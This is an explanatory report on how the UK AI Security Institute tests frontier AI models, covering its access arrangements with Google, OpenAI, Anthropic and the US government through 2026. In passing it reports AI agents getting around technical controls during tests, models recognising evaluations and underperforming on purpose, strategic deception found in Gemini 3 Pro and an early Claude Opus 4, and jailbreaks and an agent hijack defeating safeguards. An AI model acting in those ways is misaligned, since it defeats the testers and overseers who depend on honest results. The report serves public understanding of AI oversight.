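# How the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier AI models with the US government and Google in 2026

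## What the minister announced in October 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in developers' safeguards against misuse. On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, gave a speech at Imperial College London on how Britain should protect itself from AI risks. He confirmed that the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models, after work with their developers and the US government. One press report of the speech named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as a model under test.

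Companies submit their models to the institute voluntarily. Many of the leading companies are American, which gives the US government some influence over what British testers see. In September the White House wanted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic to undergo a US review before the institute tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By 11 October, the day before Narayan spoke, the White House had dropped its objection, according to a Telegraph story that Rozen (2026) summarised for Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

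### Models, evaluations and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being "frontier" once stronger ones overtake it. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. Many frontier models also work as AI agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) told MPs that such agents had got around technical controls during tests over the summer and had reached real-world systems that their operators never meant them to reach.

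An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To find out what a model can do, testers give it tasks with a checkable result, such as finding a flaw in software. They also supply the prompts, tools and computing time that bring out its full ability, a practice known as elicitation. To find out what it tends to do, they look at how it works, for instance whether it cheats on a task or oversteps its instructions. To find out what it can be made to do, they try "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get help the model would normally refuse to give.

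Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an idea of the range of risks. It covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as well as cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It also covers loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop them. Another section covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model held back.

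A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, such as filters that act while someone is using it, or monitoring that lets the company find and close abusive accounts. A developer can also control who gets which version. Google lists a "trusted access" scheme, the Fairwind Program, among its measures. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first offered the model through this program to a select group of people who defend computer systems against attack.

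Test results depend heavily on whether the institute receives the model with its safeguards on or off. If the model refuses to write attack code, a test of its ability mostly measures the refusal. If the safeguards are off, the same test shows what someone could do after stealing the model or breaking through its protections, but not how well those protections work. Saying only that the institute is "evaluating" a model doesn't make clear which of these it is measuring.

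### The institute

The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to mark a stronger emphasis on national security and crime. In his September statement, Narayan traced the institute to the commitments governments made at Bletchley and called it the first body of its kind in the world.

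Narayan gave the institute the scientific job of understanding what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they may pose, and the practical job of working with developers on security and alignment "before models are released". (Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend.) The institute also gives ministers evidence that does not come from the companies. Official language about "working with" developers is vague partly because the phrase can cover both examining the companies' products and helping to improve them.

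It is less clear than it was a year earlier which department the AI Security Institute belongs to. Its website still describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government has since rearranged its departments. The October announcement came from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, jointly with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office published the speech with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Science and digital policy now appear under these two new departmental names, while the AI minister issues his statements through the Cabinet Office. Most likely, the institute now answers to Narayan there and its website is out of date, but neither the speech nor the September statement names its parent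 department.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell run the institute and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors at the end of November. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants. It also mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" but gives no figure. The £115 million that Narayan cited in September is separate and pays for a programme on AI biosecurity and another to build the government's capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He assigned none of it to the institute's model testing.

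### The wording of the announcement

Narayan spoke at Base One, an Imperial space for technology companies. Testing was a small part of that day's news, and the Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), put it last among four headline points. The other three were possible additions to a cyber security bill, preparations for serious incidents involving AI agents, and the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. Two pilots using AI this way had helped identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities.

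The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute's scientists "are now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of advanced AI models", and that this was "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The release does not name any company or model involved in the evaluations or the earlier work.

Narayan (2026) explained the reasoning in the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, beginning with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state "lacked the capability to enforce them". The first four inspectors had thousands of mills to cover. Narayan concluded that a government facing a new technology needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws, and he presented the institute, with its "over a hundred exceptional technical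 experts", as part of that expertise. The comparison is weak at one point, because an AI company can decline to send a model, whereas a mill owner could not refuse a visit from inspectors enforcing an Act of Parliament.

The Cabinet Office quoted Narayan as telling the companies, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was an appeal, and he did not announce any power for the institute to block a release.

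He also promised that the institute would publish a first view that afternoon of the areas where it wanted progress on technical standards. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported the same day that the institute had issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models, which was presumably the promised document. The guidance sets out how testing should improve in general and is separate from any results for the models then being evaluated.

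The trade press is the source for Google's inclusion in the tests. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, wrote in Infosecurity Magazine that Narayan had revealed that the institute had resumed testing frontier models "including Gemini 4 Argon". According to Muncaster, the tests were meant to keep developers and the wider world better informed of emerging risks. Muncaster quotes Narayan directly on several other subjects but paraphrases him here, so the article is good evidence that the minister named the model but weaker evidence of his exact words. Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, covered the speech for Imperial's student newspaper and did not mention the tests.

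"Resumed" implies an interruption, which the press release does not mention. There had been two interruptions. The institute stopped some of its own work after one of its test agents caused an incident, as Narayan told Parliament in September, and later that month the White House made its request to the companies. Muncaster links the restart to the second interruption, noting that the Trump administration had earlier blocked such access for testers outside the United States. This explanation fits the release's mention of work with the US government, but it does not show whether every test the institute had halted for its own reasons was running again by October.

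### What Google and the US government contributed

The evidence varies widely for three separate claims that are easy to confuse: that Google supplies models to the institute, that Google helps run the tests, and that the US government takes part in them.

The claim that Google supplies models is well supported. Muncaster's report implies it, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the Telegraph's account that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute's website also features a new memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, a written agreement to cooperate that is not legally binding. That memorandum concerns research, so on its own it would not prove that Google hands over models for testing. It is unclear whether Google stopped sharing models for a few weeks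 or never stopped, because the reports of the September request name OpenAI and Anthropic, and only the account of its reversal adds Google.

The announcement offers almost no evidence that Google helps to run the institute's tests. "Work with leading AI developers" could mean negotiating access, setting up a secure connection to the model, or explaining how its safeguards work. Any of these would be normal preparation for an outside test, and none would put Google's staff in charge of designing or scoring it. Google runs its own evaluations of Gemini 4 Argon, but its safety report separates them from "independent external safety testing", which has its own heading under each of the three misuse risks. Until someone documents a joint test, it is sensible to assume that Google provides the model and the institute does the testing.

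The American role is the easiest to overstate. The Cabinet Office's sentence places the work with the US government before the evaluations and leaves open whether it continued during them. The only American act that the press reports describe is the withdrawal of the objection. Butcher, again relaying the Telegraph, attributes this reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, which may have been most of the "work" mentioned in the press release.

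The US government also tests Google's models separately, which makes confusion more likely. NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, announced agreements between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates the companies' models before deployment. The US and UK can therefore each test the same Google model without running a joint test.

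### Which models, which tests, and when

Reports of the speech name only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, but the word "including" implies that there were others. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is an obvious candidate, since Butcher writes that Anthropic restricted access to it after the White House intervened in September. But Narayan's announcement does not confirm that the institute was testing it, because regaining permission to test a model does not mean that testing has started.

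The tests are even less clear. "Rigorous evaluations" could refer to cyber attacks, biological weapons, the strength of safeguards, the behaviour of agents, or all of these. The Cabinet Office gave no end date and did not commit the institute to publishing its findings. Muncaster reports that the aim is to inform developers and the global community, which suggests that some findings will be shared. Either a private note to Google or a public report would fit that description, but outsiders could check the work only if the report were public.

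The case of Gemini 4 Argon shows how unclear the distinction between "before release" and "after release" has become. Pre-release testing means evaluation before the public can use a model. Google said on 30 September that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and release it only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By the next day, Kovacs had reported Google's statement that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Narayan spoke on 12 October. A day later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by two Google employees, Dragan and Popa (2026), set out the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

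When Narayan said that evaluations were under way, selected outsiders had been able to use Gemini 4 Argon for about twelve days. An evaluation during a limited release can still influence whether and how a company opens a model to everyone, but it comes too late to influence who uses it first or what protections are in place when they start. Neither the minister nor Google said when the institute's tests began. If the institute restarted its work on the model only after the White House changed course, its new results cannot have informed Google's decision of 30 September to hold the model back, though earlier British tests might have.

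## How Google and other developers give the institute access

No British law requires AI companies to give the institute access to their models. They do so under pledges made at two international summits, and under agreements that some of them have since signed with the UK government. The agreements are more specific than the pledges, but companies still largely decide when and how thoroughly their models are tested.

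### The Bletchley and Seoul pledges

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a group of governments and leading developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a plan for governments to help test new frontier models before and after release, focusing mainly on risks to national security, safety and society. The British chair's statement of the plan did not specify which models companies would hand over, how long before release they would do so, or what the testers could see.

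In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider those risks intolerable. They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, and Fortune (2025) measured Google's conduct against that promise the following spring.

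The signatories made a looser commitment on outside testing. They agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", whether these came from independent groups, a company's home government or other bodies that its government thought suitable. For Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the United States, the home government is the US government. Any of them could keep to the Seoul text without ever giving the institute access to a model, so the text is a weak basis for British testing if the US government objects, as it did in September 2026.

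### Google's two memoranda

Google supplied models to the institute well before it signed its current agreements. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also dates the start of the institute's evaluations of frontier systems to that month. In December 2025 the two sides announced a pair of memoranda, one for the government's whole relationship with Google DeepMind and one for research with the institute.

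Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed the wider agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Much of it is unrelated to testing. The parties planned to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and a version of Gemini built around England's national curriculum, and British scientists were to get priority access to Google's scientific models. In the section on security, Google DeepMind committed to exchange more technical information with the institute about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, and to give it "priority technical access" to those models.

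The second commitment is the closest thing to a public promise of access, but it appears in a sentence about joint research. The parties did not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, access ahead of other researchers, or just a quick reply to requests. They also set no timetable for tests and did not say whether the institute would receive a model with its safeguards on. The memorandum runs for 36 months, to about the end of 2028, but it is voluntary and not legally binding, so Google could stop supplying models sooner.

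The parties also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google's bids for public contracts. This matters because the department that signed was a possible customer for Gemini and also included the institute that tests it.

The research memorandum covers different work. In its announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the institute said the new partnership builds on "our existing work together on frontier model testing", which implies that testing went on under separate arrangements. The institute listed two initial topics for joint research: monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misalignment, and studying AI's effect on economic activity. Isaac and Larter added a third, "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions but still damages a person's wellbeing. They also wrote that Google would share proprietary models for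 this research, whereas the institute mentioned only "data and ideas".

Joint research may produce better tests, but it doesn't show whether a particular Gemini model is safe to release. It also makes the institute a partner of a company whose products it examines. When Fortune (2025) asked in December how this would affect the institute's objectivity, William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not directly address the question. He said that the research was "a separate kind of relationship", that it concerned future questions more than present models, and that the researchers would publish their results. No money would change hands, which removes one source of pressure on the institute. A larger one remains because the institute needs Google's goodwill to get the models at all.

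### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. *Open Letter Background Information* gives a timeline of what followed, compiled by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had published no card because it considered the release "experimental". Six days later Fortune reported that Google had not answered when asked whether the British institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the British institute.

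According to PauseAI, the model card Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but gave no detail about them. In the next update, on 9 May, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, but said it would publish only one such report for each family of models. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to that policy. Developers often adapt a model for a special purpose such as coding, and the adapted version can behave very differently from the one they tested.

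In an open letter to Google in August 2025, a group of British parliamentarians called the delay a "failure to honour" what the company had promised in Seoul and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune (2025). They also objected that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google had refused to confirm whether the institute took part in testing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

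Google's defence fits the wording of the Seoul text better than its purpose. The signatories had promised to publish their general safety frameworks by February 2025 but set no deadline for reports on individual models, so a card published three weeks after the release did not clearly break a rule. However, the public had been using the model for those three weeks with no account of its risks, and calling a release experimental doesn't make the model less capable. Isaac and Larter said the institute had tested Google's "most capable models" since 2023, which would naturally include Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their statement doesn't show whether the institute had the model before March or only afterwards.

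### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

The timing of access matters less if the institute gets only what every customer gets. Testing a public service needs no special permission, and the institute's first published results came from this kind of access. Its *Fourth progress report* describes an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models, covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. Such testing shows what help an ordinary user could get on a given day, but only after the company has released the model. When the model gives no help, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacked the ability, it refused, or a filter blocked the answer.

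Testing an early version solves the timing problem, but developers keep changing a model until they release it. The tester's findings apply to the released model only if the two versions are alike, and the developer usually judges whether they are. The difference can be large. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic trained the model further and reported that the released version was much less deceptive. Further training can also add abilities, which would make an early test falsely reassuring.

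Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its dangerous abilities directly. The developer can switch off the filters around the model or supply a variant that it has not trained to refuse. If only the filters are off, trained refusals can still hide an ability. Google has given similar access to outsiders it trusts. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that vetted cyber defenders got the model without its cyber guardrails while everyone else waited. Testers also need the protected version to judge the safeguards.

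Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If testers can read it in full, they can look for signs that the model recognised a test, planned to deceive someone or reached a right answer by a wrong route. A final score alone does not show such details. In Google's own cyber tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of twelve hard challenges, but on two of them it used a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted both as solved.

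Information about training helps a tester decide how far to trust that reasoning. If a developer rewards a model for thoughts that look harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking thoughts whatever it goes on to do. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company penalised long reasoning during training and, with minor exceptions, calculated other rewards without looking at the reasoning. It rated 99.98% of the transcripts it checked as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. Those ratings cover only the reasoning the model wrote down, so they can't rule out that it left out something important.

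Testers also need to know whether the developer trained a model on their questions, since memorised answers would inflate its score. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial that addresses this problem by hiding the questions from Google. Outside testers run confidential tests on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a cryptographic "box", so that no one can use the questions to prepare later models. Google's partners in the trial are Singapore's AI safety institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. Flash Lite models are at the lightweight end of Google's range, so the method has not yet been shown to work on the kind of model that most worries the institute.

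### Gemini 3 Pro from hand-over to publication

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published its safety framework report the same month, which makes it the best example of outside testing of a Gemini release. Google assesses its models against "critical capability levels", at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm if nobody took countermeasures. It sets an "alert threshold" below each level as an early warning. Google uses benchmark scores from development to help decide when a model needs the full set of tests.

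Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave outside testers what it called "a similar earlier version" of the model. Its launch announcement listed the institute among the bodies that had received early access, and Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3. In its account of the external tests, Google did not say when it handed over the model, how long the testers had, whether the safeguards were on, or whether the testers could read the model's full reasoning.

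The testers then used methods of their own choosing. Google reported what they found under each type of risk but attributed the work only to "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't tell which findings, if any, came from the institute:

- On chemical and biological weapons, testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training. It gave others little help and sometimes set them back.
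- On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to help an attacker significantly.
- On extremism and harm to democracy, they sent about 75,000 prompts and recorded a low rate of overtly harmful replies.
- On sabotage of AI research, they found it more able than earlier Gemini models but inconsistent on complicated tasks with many steps.

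In cybersecurity, where testers compared it with people, the model was faster at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones.

The outside testers' least comfortable finding was that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists reviewed the tests and accepted that users might occasionally meet such behaviour when the model worked as an agent. They concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at acting unnoticed or at working out its own situation. That may well have been right, but Google was judging an adverse finding about its own product, and the report doesn't record whether the testers agreed.

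To decide whether results from the earlier version held for the finished one, Google compared the two on its general capability tests, found no material change, and ran limited extra tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It did not report any outside testing of the final version. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks but had reached none of the critical levels, and that it was acceptable to release.

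Google published promptly, a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the public received only Google's summary of the outside tests. Google wrote that these tests had informed its decision and confirmed that its approach was effective. It gave no example of a test that led it to change the model or its safeguards.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4

Three months later, Google released a stronger model and published less about outside testing. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes results from the company's own full evaluation but mentions no external testers of severe risks. For more detail, Google referred readers to its report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro.

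Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google had discounted the deception in Gemini 3 Pro for two reasons: the model had weak situational awareness, and it was poor at acting unnoticed. The new model was no better at acting unnoticed, so the second reason still held, and its uneven results on the other awareness tests kept it below the alert threshold. The improvement was still a good reason to repeat the outside deception tests, but Google's card does not mention that anyone did.

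Google's rules allow this kind of variation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the policy behind these assessments, commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". British law does not require external involvement, so Google decides when it is appropriate.

The institute may have had just a few days with Gemini 4 Argon before its general release, if Google stopped sharing the model in September and resumed only when the White House relented. The limited release to cybersecurity partners, which Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, lasted less than two weeks. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The day before, Narayan had told his audience at Imperial that the institute was testing the newest models.

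Google's safety report for Argon covers the outside tests risk by risk, as the Gemini 3 Pro report did. It also has a separate section on work with other third parties.

Google introduced another model, Carbon, on 28 October, fifteen days after Argon's general release. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities", where "long horizon" refers to tasks that take many steps. Releases this close together are hard on outside testers, who may still be testing one model when the next arrives. To test Carbon properly before release, an institute would have needed access to it while Argon was still new.

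### How OpenAI and Anthropic compare

OpenAI's access arrangements have the same legal weakness as Google's. Its agreements with the British institute and CAISI are voluntary, and its memorandum with the UK government provides for joint work on understanding and reducing security risks. But OpenAI has published more than Google about what the testers did. It described joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse and tests of complete products for security flaws, and said this work led to practical improvements.

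The difference is clearest in how companies identify their testers. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists nine outside testers for one developer and the subjects each covered. The developer is very probably OpenAI, because the list includes the red team of Microsoft, its long-standing partner. The British institute tested cyber, biological and chemical abilities and tried to break through the safeguards. No outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. Google has published nothing as detailed about the British institute's work on Gemini 3 Pro, and the length of access is unknown.

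Anthropic also names outside testers in its system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models. Readers can then ask the testers whether the company has described their findings fairly. It is better still when the testers publish their own reports, because readers can see the methods and caveats in the testers' own words. In late 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

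## The US government's part in British testing

The US government has no formal authority over the institute. In 2024 the two governments tested unreleased models side by side, but by September 2026 the White House was asking companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them.

### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

The formal link dates from 1 April 2024, when Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, agreed a memorandum of understanding on how the two countries' AI safety institutes would work together. Both governments had created their institutes the previous November.

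According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, covering methods, infrastructure and procedures. They planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and to explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts limits this sharing considerably, because the memorandum does not override a developer's condition that an institute keep the results of testing its model to itself. The summary contains no promise of access to unreleased models, which only the companies could grant.

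The American institute soon signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It intended to work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on safety improvements, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

The planned exercise on a public model took place that autumn. The British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. All three used the same question sets, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages, and their technical staff met weekly to coordinate. NIST acknowledged that some of the questions were probably too easy to show much about the model. The institutes cared more about learning how to run a test together than about the scores.

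Before Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the UK and US AI Safety Institutes both examined it for biological and cyber abilities, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as "separate but complementary tests". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) calls it parallel testing, which is a better description because the institutes shared a period of access, a set of comparison models and a published report, but each ran and reported its own tasks.

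The American testers tried public jailbreaks against the models' safeguards, and the British testers added privately developed ones. Both groups routinely got past the protections. The report contains only American findings on biology because the British institute chose not to publish its own.

The institutes repeated the exercise, without the safeguard tests, on OpenAI's o1, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records. Their cyber results for the two models show how much the choice of tasks matters:

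| Model tested | US institute: 40 public challenges | British institute: "apprentice" level challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% solved; best comparison model 35% | 36% solved; best comparison model 29% |
| o1 | 45% solved; best comparison model 35% | 36% solved; best comparison model 46% |

Both times, the institutes disagreed about whether the new model beat the best older model. American testers placed Sonnet slightly behind and o1 ahead, while British testers found the opposite. Some of the gaps are tiny. On forty challenges, 32.5% and 35% differ by one challenge, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The British percentages also cover only one level of difficulty. Even so, anyone who saw just one set of results would have been too confident about which model was better at hacking, which is a practical argument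 for a second tester.

According to the o1 report, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US team with its cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so both teams had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. They cautioned that a better-prepared version might score higher.

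In both cases the developer received the findings before releasing the model. The findings became public about four weeks after Sonnet's release and two weeks after o1's.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the UK institute's American partner, the US AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. CAISI stayed within NIST and became the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, according to NIST (2025).

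The change of name affected the tests less than the rhetoric suggested. Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The British institute, which had dropped "Safety" from its own name four months earlier, also tested for all three. CAISI's other task, examining foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, had more to do with competition between states.

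The two governments renewed the link in September 2025 as part of a wider technology agreement. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the administration promised to strengthen and "refocus" the partnership between CAISI and the institute. The two bodies would share good practice in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The summary does not mention joint tests or early access to models. In the preamble to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the governments recognised each other as "most trusted security and defense partners", a description that fits poorly with what happened a year later.

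By then, CAISI and the institute were working on different problems even when they worked with the same company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest example. The British institute spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, while CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. About half of their attempts succeeded, allowing them to control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It announced both pieces of work together but did not describe any joint test by the two bodies.

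CAISI's agreement with Google DeepMind followed on 5 May 2026, alongside similar ones with Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail about access than the memorandum between Google and the British government. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

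NIST did not mention the British institute. In 2024, by contrast, the US government had announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI alongside its plans to work with Britain. Those agreements had also changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that they "reflect updated MOUs". The two institutes may still have been exchanging results privately, but the US government was no longer presenting its tests as part of a joint effort with Britain.

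Outsiders see only part of CAISI's work. NIST promised feedback to developers and a clear understanding within government, but did not commit to publishing reports. CAISI can't publish classified findings, and a full report on an unreleased model would reveal a company's plans. CAISI did publish an evaluation of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, and CAISI depends on the cooperation of American companies.

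### The executive order and the unpublished framework

The May agreements were a change for an administration that had until then put rapid innovation first. Around this time, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a planned executive order. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that the order would give intelligence and other agencies a role in reviewing advanced models.

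Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It provided for a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before wider release, and ruled out turning that process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Later that month, OpenAI's executives were still saying no such process existed.

The government had meanwhile started to intervene in other ways. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which kept foreign users from both models until it lifted the controls. About two weeks after that order, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request before a release and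 attributed the news to one unnamed source. OpenAI agreed, according to a source cited in Gold's CNN article, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government now had to approve the partners who received early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. An unnamed White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. The official may be right in law, but the government had shown in June that it could cut off a model's foreign users, so companies had good reason to treat its requests as more than suggestions.

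US officials finished the framework for voluntary testing in early August. It covers a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cited unnamed people familiar with a meeting between officials and companies, who said the framework applies only to "closed" models, whose developers keep the underlying code private. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) counted Google among the main developers of closed models and noted that the White House might never release the framework's details. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

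This secrecy affects the British institute. Without the text, no one outside the process can tell how long American testing takes, when it counts as finished, or whether a participating company may share its model with an ally in the meantime.

### How Anthropic came to withhold Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The model has relaxed safeguards and is meant for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let American organisations test the model but had not submitted it to the institute, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release.

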